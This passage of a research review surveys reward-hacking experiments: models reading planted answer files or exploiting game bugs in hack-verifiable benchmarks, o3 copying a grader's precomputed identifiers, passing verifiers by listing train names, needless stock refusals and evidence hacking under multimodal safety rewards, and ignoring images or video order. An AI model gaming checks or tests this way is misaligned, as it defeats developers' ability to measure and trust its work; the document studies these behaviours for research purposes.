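The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. All six percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single response. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The run produced 12,800 responses, at 128 per step, and a word with a rate of 0.16% would appear in about 20 of them even if the model learned nothing. A much rarer exploit, like the one-in-a-million guess discussed earlier, might never appear, so in practice the length of the run limits how rare an exploit can be and still be found.

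*Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, explains that if developers could show that an exploit was too rare for a training run to sample, they could conclude that the run was very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. However, very small probabilities are hard to estimate because many different texts can carry out the same exploit.

Realistic exploits may also be harder to learn than single words. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on coding problems produced hacking less readily than the researchers expected. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

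Besides the word's rarity, some of the delay for "Tuesday" may reflect how much of the story had to change to fit it. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, making "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "river" 10 points more common. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else.

### Making a leaked answer harder to decode

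Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, varied how much work a model had to do to use an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts always included a hint that leaked the correct answer. In the easiest version, the hint gave the answer directly. In the others, the model had to work it out in one, two or three steps. For example, a hint for the answer 12 might read "3×3+3".

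With the direct hint, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra step of decoding made the exploit harder and delayed it, but the reward still ended near 1.0 in every version.

Decoding even the hardest hint was probably much easier than solving the problem, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the exploit takes as much work as the honest solution. In that case, the exploit would have little advantage. The harder hints did require the model to write out the decoding in its reasoning, where a monitor could notice it more easily.

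### Harder games and longer tasks for finished models

The experiments above measure how quickly an exploit spreads during training, while other tests measure how often a model uses an exploit after training has ended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, built from a collection of text-based games.

Each model had access to a simulated file system alongside the game, with exploits planted in it. One file might contain the answer, and the game's source code might contain a deliberate bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug completes any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. A program flags a run if the model reads the answer file or uses the bug. The hack rate is the share of flagged runs. It is easy to compute, but it also counts runs where the model opens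 the answer file while only exploring the file system.

Five models each played three games at five levels of difficulty. Wordle ranged from six allowed guesses down to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle from 5 random shuffling moves to 50. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models in most games. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so an estimate of a true 30% hack rate would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

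Some of the games changed in length as well as difficulty. The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so the harder versions give a model much more time to explore. Wordle provides better evidence about the effect of difficulty because its harder versions have fewer turns.

In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the honest task the same but varied how well they hid the file containing the Wordle answer. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never did otherwise.

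This looks different from the hint experiment, where extra difficulty only caused a delay. A finished model that finds the file in one run gets no benefit from it in the next, while in training a single success makes the exploit more likely in later attempts. Something similar happened when models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

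#### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as searching service logs and building data pipelines. In one task, models had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found the grading system's file of precomputed identifiers and copied them.

The harder variants had up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more decoys. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hack rate rose for all 13 models, which would be very unlikely if difficulty had no effect. Thaman points out that the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.0% to 1.8%, is not statistically significant by itself.

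Longer tasks also give a model more chances to hack. The last column of the table shows the hacking rate that would be expected on the hard variants if the number of tool calls rose from 12 to 23 but the chance of hacking at each call stayed the same.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
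| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra calls could account for the whole rise in the models that hacked most, but in those that rarely hacked, the rise was larger than this rough calculation predicts, so difficulty may have had its own effect. Adding decoys may also have added opportunities to hack, because the benchmark counts decoys among the information near the grading system that agents might misuse. Thaman, however, describes the available exploits as unchanged between the two variants.

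In linked tasks, the length of the chain does not seem to fully explain hacking. Hack rates jumped when a chain reached five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The fifth task is the first whose grader uses hidden data, so the model cannot check its own work. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive at this point. If so, uncertainty about whether an honest answer will pass can encourage hacking even when the model can produce one.

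### Harder tasks mean more failed honest attempts

A hack rate can rise because honest attempts fail more often, or because the model is more likely to use the exploit after they fail. Results in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) can be used to separate these two causes. In its logic puzzles, the model reads descriptions of trains and must give a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers rename all the trains and check again, since a real rule will still work but a list of names won't.

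GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 37 of 250 easy puzzles and 184 of 250 hard ones, a fivefold increase. The share of puzzles it solved honestly fell from 74% to 3%. Among the puzzles it did not solve honestly, shortcut use rose only from about 57% to 76%. Most of the increase therefore came from the model failing more puzzles, not from using the shortcut more often when it failed. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the study's totals mostly reflect its behavior.

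However, failing at a task is not enough to make a model hack. GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hard puzzles and never used the shortcut. On the same puzzles, GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and 59 at its highest, even though its honest accuracy rose from 8% to 44%. More reasoning seems to have helped it find both real rules and shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues also show that training with the simple verifier can produce such a tendency. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the simple verifier and one with the stricter verifier, which renames the trains. In the run with the simple verifier, the rewards from the two verifiers began to diverge around step 250 of 500, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The stricter verifier's reward levelled off in the first run as the gap opened.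 This fits the idea that exploits take over when a model stops getting better at the actual task, but the exploit may instead have caused the model to stop improving.

### Ambiguity about what is allowed

In the TextArena games, the prompt mentions the file system without making clear whether the model may read every file. Some of what the benchmark counts as hacking could therefore come from unclear instructions. Roth, Samanta and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models, but not to zero.

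*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a later benchmark, uses 89 programming and system tasks and places the reference solution and tests in a folder that the model can open. It varies the instructions in more detail while keeping the tasks and this exploit the same.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
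| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

For most of these models, much of the hacking without a warning seems to happen because the limits on what is allowed are unclear. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the file containing the solution and offered to redo the work without it. Hack rates remained substantial with the vague warning, which is the more realistic condition because developers usually don't know which exploits a task contains.

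The models in this benchmark are far more capable than those in Prime Intellect's runs and were not rewarded for disobeying, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Prime Intellect's finding that an instruction sped up hacking. In Prime Intellect's runs, every response that broke the instruction by writing "silver" earned extra reward, so training gradually overrode whatever effect the instruction had.

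With the vague warning, models also hacked more on tasks that took longer to solve honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used harder variants of the same task, but these were different tasks, so they may have differed in other ways. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so extra time at the end is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Why training and testing seem to disagree

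In Prime Intellect's experiments, exploits spread quickly on both very easy and very hard tasks. In tests of finished models, hacking increased with difficulty. The results differ partly because Prime Intellect measured how training changes a model, while the other tests measured what a trained model does, and partly because the exploits were different.

Reading the answer to a Wordle puzzle replaces solving it, so someone who can easily solve the puzzle gains little from looking. By contrast, writing "silver" earns extra reward whether or not the response follows the rules, so it remains worthwhile even when the response already does the visible task perfectly.

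The table uses the GRPO formula to show how the average advantage of a rare exploit in a large group depends on whether honest attempts succeed 5%, 50% or 95% of the time. The substitute exploit always passes a right-or-wrong check. The additional exploit earns a hidden reward with a weight of 0.1 and doesn't affect whether the response is correct.

| Honest success rate | Substitute for the task | Addition to the task |
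|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.4 | +0.51 |
| 50% | +1.0 | +0.22 |
| 95% | +0.23 | +0.51 |

Training reinforces the substitute most on hard tasks and hardly at all on easy ones, which matches the tests of finished models. It reinforces the addition more on very easy and very hard tasks than on those in between, which matches Prime Intellect's runs. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In a training experiment with a substitute exploit, use of the exploit should rise steadily with task difficulty.

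*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained on each set with a single right-or-wrong reward. Problems of medium difficulty improved the model most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and problems the model never solved in those attempts helped least. When the researchers trained on one problem at a time, some of the hardest ones made the model much worse on other problems. In one case, the model had earned the reward for a geometry problem by writing only the correct answer, "40", with no reasoning.

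The study measured accuracy, not a hack rate, so it cannot show how common such shortcuts were. But easy problems did no comparable harm, as one would expect when there is no additional reward to gain.

### When one task saturates before another

Tasks in a mixture rarely become easy at the same time. Suppose a model trains on mathematics and chart drawing and soon answers every mathematics problem correctly. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that learning from those problems stalls if the reward depends only on the answer. Hacking the mathematics task would then earn the model no additional reward.

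This changes if the mathematics reward includes a small bonus, such as one for brevity. Once every answer is correct, only the bonus varies, and giving it a low weight does not weaken its effect under GRPO. The correctness check still limits the damage, because a response that becomes too short to be correct loses far more reward than it gains. When every answer is wrong, this limit disappears because there is no correctness reward to lose. A task that is too hard is therefore more dangerous in this respect than one that is too easy.

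Saturation also changes how much each task influences the model. Suppose three tasks contribute equally to each update and one has a weak verifier. When the other two saturate, the task with the weak verifier provides all the remaining signal. If it is also the hardest task, honest successes are rare and GRPO strongly reinforces any exploit that works. Wang, Joshi and colleagues show that a model can learn an exploit even when only part of the data has the flaw. They leaked answers in about a quarter of the training problems, all from a set of olympiad questions, and the model learned to use them.

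A saturated task can still offer some protection against an exploit that spreads to it. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem used to be correct, but one now gives a vague answer that a weak judge on another task would accept. The mathematics checker rejects it, and that response gets an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages it. A sampler that favours problems of middle difficulty, like the one Zhipu AI used, would have mostly stopped choosing that problem, so this correction might never happen. Keeping a small share of solved problems in the mixture would preserve the correction but waste some computation.

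Prime Intellect combined its two rewards on the same response, so its experiments do not test these predictions about separate tasks. A direct test would be to train a model on two tasks, plant an exploit in one, and vary only how soon the other saturates. This would be cheap with a model as small as the one Prime Intellect used, since each run cost about $0.64 and took half an hour.

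## Experiments with models that read images and video

When a program checks only the final answer to a question about a picture, a model can earn as much reward by ignoring the picture as by reading it carefully, and sometimes more. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 60% of the time but could guess the right answer from the wording of the question 70% of the time. Training on the final answer will then favour guessing. Accuracy on those questions rises by ten percentage points, so this is reward hacking only if the designers wanted the model to read charts. The harm appears later, on questions whose wording doesn't help.

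Wang and colleagues call this habit "thinking over seeing". They also describe models that game object-location tasks by drawing a box around the whole picture or shrinking the box to a single pixel. How well this works depends on the scoring rule. If the target covers 5% of the picture, a box around everything has an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.05, but it passes a rule that only requires the box to contain the target. Some developers therefore penalise box size or raise the IoU threshold during training.

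### Answering with the picture removed

*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports tests in which trained models answered questions without the real pictures. The models had been trained with ViRL39K, a public collection of questions about pictures. Accuracy on MathVista rose from 61.9% to 65.4% when solid black or white images replaced the real ones. Average accuracy was 56.3% without images and 55.8% with them. The researchers conclude that rewarding the final answer teaches a model to treat pictures as noise.

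That result is hard to reconcile with measurements in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Before training, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model scored 68.2% on MathVista with the pictures and 36.6% without them. After a short training run in which two thirds of the prompts came from ViRL39K, it scored 69.6% and 36.7%. Differences in models, prompts or answer checking might explain the conflict, but one set of tests is not enough to support the claim that removing pictures helps.

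Guessing also makes scores without pictures look better than they are. Ye and colleagues correct for it by calculating

(accuracy without the picture − chance) / (accuracy with the picture − chance).

On the benchmark BLINK, where chance is 37.7%, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% with pictures and 40.9% without them. Without pictures, it kept 83% of its total accuracy but only 27% of its accuracy above chance. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics with diagrams, the corresponding figures are 85% and 66%.

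A model can answer some questions without the picture even before reinforcement learning, so these tests don't show what reinforcement learning changed. To measure that, researchers have to vary the training.

### Three rewards for safety questions

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about pictures. For example, a model should answer a question about chopping vegetables paired with a picture of a kitchen knife. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example responses, then trained it with GRPO on 415 benign and 234 risky questions. In a second version, they added 260 ambiguous questions.

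The experiment compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward is based on the question's risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", not on what an answer says. The answer-aware reward gives smaller scores for refusing or answering and adds 3√c, where c is the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the response. The evidence-aware reward adds credit for naming things on a list of the picture's contents and deducts for content words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

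| Question | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The answer-aware columns leave out the credit for matching words. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 for every word in the response.

In the outcome-only reward, Yao and colleagues deliberately made the decision worth 6 points on a risky question and 3 on a benign one, which should push the model towards refusing. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which largely cancels this difference, just as it cancels a change in the scale of one task's reward.

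On benign questions, the deduction for length may matter more. When all eight responses are answers, their outcome-only scores differ mainly because of their length, and the division magnifies those differences. Training then favours short answers whether or not they are useful. On ambiguous questions, training does push the model towards refusing, because the outcome-only reward gives refusals 1.5 points more.

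#### How the study measures hacking

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the reference check. For each response, this judge received the picture, the question, the risk label and a reference answer. Let y be a response after reinforcement learning, y₀ the response to the same question before it, r the training reward and s the judge's score from 0 to 10. The study's main measures are:

- hacking rate = P(the judge labels y a hack)
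- newly rewarded failure rate = P(the judge labels y a hack, given that r(y) > r(y₀))
- reward-oracle gap = average of s(y) − s(y₀)
- worse rate = P(s(y) < s(y₀))

Yao and colleagues told the judge to count needless refusals, stock refusals and generic answers as hacks, so the hacking rate is measured without regard to the reward. Refusing a benign question counts as a hack even though it earns 3 points less than answering under the outcome-only reward. Such a refusal may be a side effect of training that rewarded refusals on other questions, but it did not raise the reward on that question.

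The newly rewarded failure rate addresses this by looking only at responses whose reward went up. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and 50 of the 100 earn more reward than before. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, above the overall rate of 40%, so hacks are over-represented among the responses whose reward went up. Yao and colleagues found this pattern at 2B and 32B under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, and concluded that reinforcement learning "actively creates" failures.

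The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for whether y₀ was already a hack. If a model shortens a needless refusal from 30 words to 10, its reward rises by 0.2 and the response counts as a newly rewarded failure, although the model was already failing in the same way. Counting only cases where the judge had accepted y₀ would fix this.

The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, and a negative value means that responses got worse. The name is misleading because the formula doesn't include the reward.

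#### Results from 2B to 32B

Yao and colleagues sort the exploits into three types. In decision hacking, the model refuses or answers because the reward favours that decision. In evidence hacking, it earns reward by mentioning objects in the picture that it doesn't use to answer. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template regardless of the question. One response can belong to more than one type.

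The table gives the hacking rate on 320 benign and risky test questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and the answer-aware reward did better than the outcome-only one at every size. Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate more than halved between 2B and 32B, but the average change in the judge's score only improved from −0.98 to −0.64. At 32B, 54.9% of responses were worse than before reinforcement learning.

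The judge labelled only 18.3% of the 32B responses as hacks, so at least two thirds of the worse ones were not hacks by its standard. The deduction for length could explain many of these, because the judge scored responses partly on how informative they were. Training the same model without that deduction would be a simple way to test this. The worse rate also counts drops of any size, so it exaggerates the damage if most drops are small.

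With the answer-aware reward at 32B, the average score rose by 0.22, but 26.4% of responses got worse. At 8B, the average rose by only 0.01, even though many individual responses changed and 41.7% got worse.

Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct formatting on questions about charts. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. This gap is to be expected, because the reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

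The judge belongs to the same family as the models it assessed, so it could misread a picture in the same way as the trained model and accept the mistake. Another Qwen model wrote the reference answers, and the answer-aware reward gives credit for using words from such answers. Some of that reward's lead could therefore come from imitating the style of the references that the judge uses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a model instead of large-scale human ratings. Even a few hundred human ratings would help show how reliable the judge's labels are.

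#### Keyword checks and judge checks of visual evidence

The evidence-aware reward gives the model more information about the picture than the answer-aware reward does, yet it produced more hacking at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. With 320 questions, a rate of 25.5% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so no single difference is convincing. A small real effect is still plausible because all four differences are in the same direction.

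The keyword rule gives partial credit to a refusal that lists the objects in the picture, even if it uses none of them to answer the question. The rule can also penalize accurate descriptions. If the list contains "chair" and the model writes "stool", the rule counts "stool" as a hallucination unless the word appears in the reference answer.

On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword rule with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported a response's claims. The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% under the answer-aware reward. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable, which fits Zhipu AI's experience with weak verifiers.

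That may be right, but the comparison changes both the task and the verifier. Judge checks might also have helped on safety questions, or keyword checks might have been harmless on charts. The same model also acted as the verifier in training and the reference check afterwards, so the trained model could have learned what this particular judge accepts. A better test would use both verifiers on the same safety questions and have people or an unrelated model assess the results.

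#### Ambiguous questions

Adding ambiguous questions to the test set raised the hacking rate. The 2B model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the evidence-aware reward. Of the 512 questions in the larger test set, 182 were ambiguous. If the rate on the other questions stayed the same, the model must have hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous ones under the outcome-only reward and about 40% under the answer-aware reward.

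Yao and colleagues attribute the hacking to the design of the reward, not the difficulty of the questions. This is plausible for the outcome-only reward, which scores refusals higher even though the reference response to an ambiguous question is an answer with a short safety note. But the answer-aware reward scores answers higher, and adding ambiguous questions still raised its hacking rate by 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the outcome-only reward, so something else must contribute. The model may have trouble telling ambiguous questions from risky ones, or the judge may be stricter about ambiguous questions. The results can't separate these possibilities because both the training set and the test set changed.

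#### Comparing training algorithms

Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and DAPO on models with 2B, 4B and 8B parameters. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with different limits on how far one update can change a response's probability.

This comparison used an artificial reward that did not depend on the picture or the question. It gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further deduction for long responses.

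Across model sizes, GRPO's hacking rate ranged from 48% to 53% and RLOO's from 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues describe GRPO as "consistently most resistant", although DAPO's rate at 8B was lower than any of GRPO's. They acknowledge that DAPO had the lower rate at 8B but still recommend GRPO when the model's size is unknown.

A lower hacking rate here may also reflect slower learning rather than a better algorithm, because an algorithm that optimised this reward perfectly would refuse every question. At 2B, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether one of them does less damage for the same gain. Even then, rewarding a single sentence has little in common with the usual case, in which honest work also earns some reward.

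### Penalising answers that ignore the order of events

None of the measures above directly tests whether a model uses the picture. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested this for video by shuffling the frames. The questions are about the order of events, so a model that follows the video should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled. Xu's visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stay the same, measured on 640 five-option questions that were not in the training data.

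Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with GRPO. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct formatting. In some runs he also subtracted a penalty λ whenever the answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling.

Without the penalty, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same path. The model already gave the same answer about three times out of four at the start, so training strengthened an existing habit. Xu, however, describes the early score as low and the model as genuinely sensitive to the shuffling.

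A model that gives the same answer after the frames are shuffled may still have used the video. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, and a model could work out from the individual frames that someone opened a box before taking out its contents. The score measures only the model's reliance on frame order.

The table shows how the penalty changed the results once the score had levelled off. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

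| Penalty λ | Same answer after shuffling | Accuracy | Right and unchanged | Right and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the model's accuracy and that the penalty removed this inflation, leaving a substantial number of answers grounded in the video. But with λ = 2, only 17% of answers were both right and dependent on frame order (last column), and most of the right answers that remained still did not depend on it.

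The penalty probably caused much of the loss of accuracy. With λ = 1, a well-formatted right answer that stays the same when the frame order changes gets a reward of 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.1. With λ = 2, the right answer gets −1. So if the model can answer a question correctly whatever the frame order, it gets a higher reward for answering wrong.

The penalty may also create an exploit. A right answer earns full reward if the model gives a different answer to the shuffled video, so the model could learn to recognise shuffled frames and switch its answer. This trick would also lower the score, which uses the same kind of shuffling as the penalty. Another check, such as removing the few seconds of video that contain the answer, would help detect it.

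#### Forming and reversing the shortcut

With a moderate penalty (λ = 1) from the start, the score rose to about 0.89 and later fell to 0.67, so the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. The reversal took longer than the rise. With λ = 2, the score fell sooner but fluctuated more.

Xu also took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The score fell to 0.60 for the checkpoint from before the rise. It ended at roughly 0.74 to 0.78 for the checkpoint from during the rise, and stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88 for the one from after it. Xu concludes that there is a critical window and that the penalty works much better before the shortcut has formed.

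Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since the early checkpoint began about 0.15 lower than the late one. Fifty steps may also have been too few, because the run with λ = 1 throughout reversed an equally strong shortcut within 150 steps. That run is also a problem for the idea of a window, because it had the penalty from the first step and still formed the shortcut, while a run that received the same penalty slightly later did not. With one run per condition, chance could explain some of this. Early correction is still sensible, but the evidence does not show that late correction fails.

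### Training without pictures

Shuffling frames tests what a trained model uses. To test what a model learns from, Ye and colleagues hid the pictures during training and restored them for the test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded correct answers. Each training question came with the real diagram, a caption describing it, a plain grey image, or nothing. The untrained model's accuracy was 17.5%. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over three runs, tested with the real diagrams.

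| Shown in training | Gain in accuracy | Share of the gain with real diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Caption | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Grey image | 12.5 points | 52% |

More than half of the improvement occurred even when models saw no diagrams in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with grey images in place of the diagrams achieved 78% of the improvement. The trained models still used the diagrams in the test, because no training condition gained more than five points when they were removed. Training had apparently improved a skill other than reading diagrams, such as geometric reasoning, which the models could then apply to diagrams they could already read.

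Learning to state answers in a form that the checker recognises may explain some of the gain, but it can't be the main explanation, because the shares were about the same on the 497 of 601 questions for which the checker could already extract an answer from the untrained model. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) reports similar gains in physics from training without images. Those gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the question text, which suggests that the gains came mainly from the wording.

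These gains are not reward hacking in themselves, since the models did answer more questions correctly. But the higher score is not evidence of better vision. Ye and colleagues tested vision separately with pairs of pictures that share a question but have different answers. A model must get both right, so one that ignores the pictures and gives the same answer twice scores zero. Training with real diagrams improved reading a value at a marked position by 14.3 points, while training with grey images improved it by 13.8. Finding a named point and reading its coordinate improved by only 1.8 points, even with real diagrams.

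In two longer runs of 400 steps, with real diagrams and a trainable vision component, accuracy on Geometry3K rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, while the score for finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The longer runs also differed in data and reward, so their length may not be the cause. The score for finding points could also have fallen without an exploit, because no reward covered that skill.

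### Questions that need the picture

Ye and colleagues then kept the reward simple, half for correctness and half for formatting, and changed the questions. They generated pictures of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In one picture the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in a paired picture it is at (6, −1). The answer to the same question therefore changes from −1 to 6, and the text alone doesn't reveal it. Without the picture, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in only 0.3% of attempts.

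Training used scenes with 8 or 12 points, and the main test used scenes with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. The training reward had already passed 0.97 by step 13, so accuracy can keep rising, as well as fall, while the reward stays flat.

A control group was trained on the same questions with grey images in place of the pictures. Over four seeds, it averaged about 39% after 30 steps, slightly below the untrained model, while the models that saw the pictures averaged about 75%. This gap alone doesn't establish that the models learned from the pictures, because the control group may have failed for lack of reward rather than lack of pictures. Even by step 30, only 2% to 5% of its responses were right, so it earned almost no reward for correctness and had very little left to learn from once it had learned the format.

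#### The same questions with a shortcut

Ye and colleagues largely solved this problem in another condition, where they kept the pictures but added captions that another model had written without seeing the questions. The captions offered a partial shortcut, since the untrained model could answer 58% of questions about 8-point scenes and about 45% of those about 12-point scenes from the caption alone.

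By step 30, models trained with captions were correct 97% to 99% of the time in training, about as often as those trained without captions. But on tests using 20-point scenes with the picture alone, their accuracy had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions. The gap appeared with each of the three seeds. Restoring the captions in the test raised their accuracy to between 61% and 66%, still below what the models trained without captions achieved from the picture alone.

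The training reward would not have revealed this difference in skill. But captions also made the questions easier. At the first step, models were right 52% to 57% of the time with captions and 29% to 34% without them. Under GRPO, a model learns little from prompts it already answers reliably, so some of the gap could come from the easier start. Adding harder scenes until both groups began at the same accuracy would separate the two explanations.

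#### Mixing the two kinds of question

Ye and colleagues also trained on mixtures of these questions and ordinary ones from ViRL39K, with the same reward and the same total number of prompts. The untrained model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 50.9%.

| Share of questions that need the picture | Gain on 20-point scenes | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
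| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

When the scenes made up one third of the training data, the model achieved more than 80% of the full gain on them and scored about three points lower on ordinary questions than with training on those questions alone. Training only on the scenes caused a much larger drop on ordinary questions. Nearly all of the drop was on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%, probably because the scenes had no answer options and training on them made the model less likely to choose from a list. The checker for the scenes was accurate throughout, so the drop was due to interference between tasks.

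Each mixture had only one run, and coordinate scenes are much simpler than photographs or real charts. Still, the result suggests that developers can counter visual shortcuts in a task mixture without changing the verifier, by including enough questions that a model cannot answer without the visual input.

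## Experiments with models that generate images and vector graphics

A request to draw a picture rarely has a single correct result, unlike a question about a picture, which usually has a known answer. Thousands of pictures would satisfy "a red bicycle leaning against a wall", so training has to rely on scores that each measure only part of what makes a picture good.

The experiments cover language models and diffusion models. The language models write vector graphics as SVG code, which a separate program, the renderer, turns into pixels. The diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps to produce an image.

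### How a program scores a picture

The simplest score is pixel error, which requires a target picture. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained language models to redraw a given picture as SVG code. They rescaled the pixel values of both pictures to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward was 1 minus the mean squared difference, with a minimum of −1. This equals 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of pixel values, so a perfect copy gets 1 and an uncorrelated one gets −1. A uniformly faded copy also gets 1, because the rescaling undoes the fading.

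Pixel error penalises small shifts heavily. If a line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, it no longer overlaps the original. On simple line icons, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's pixel error from 6.2 to 7.4, even though its images' similarity to the targets, measured by DINO, rose from 85 to 90 out of 100.

DINO compares features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. Two pictures with similar shapes get similar features even if their pixels don't line up. LPIPS also compares features but reports a distance, so lower is better. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, so it can compare a picture with a text prompt when there is no target picture.

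Other scores are more directly about quality. An aesthetic predictor rates how attractive a picture looks, regardless of the prompt. Preference models such as HPSv2.1 and PickScore are trained on people's choices between pictures.

Verifiable rewards for images check a few properties and don't measure the rest of the picture. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. For prompts that ask for written words, a text-recognition program compares the words in the image with the ones requested.

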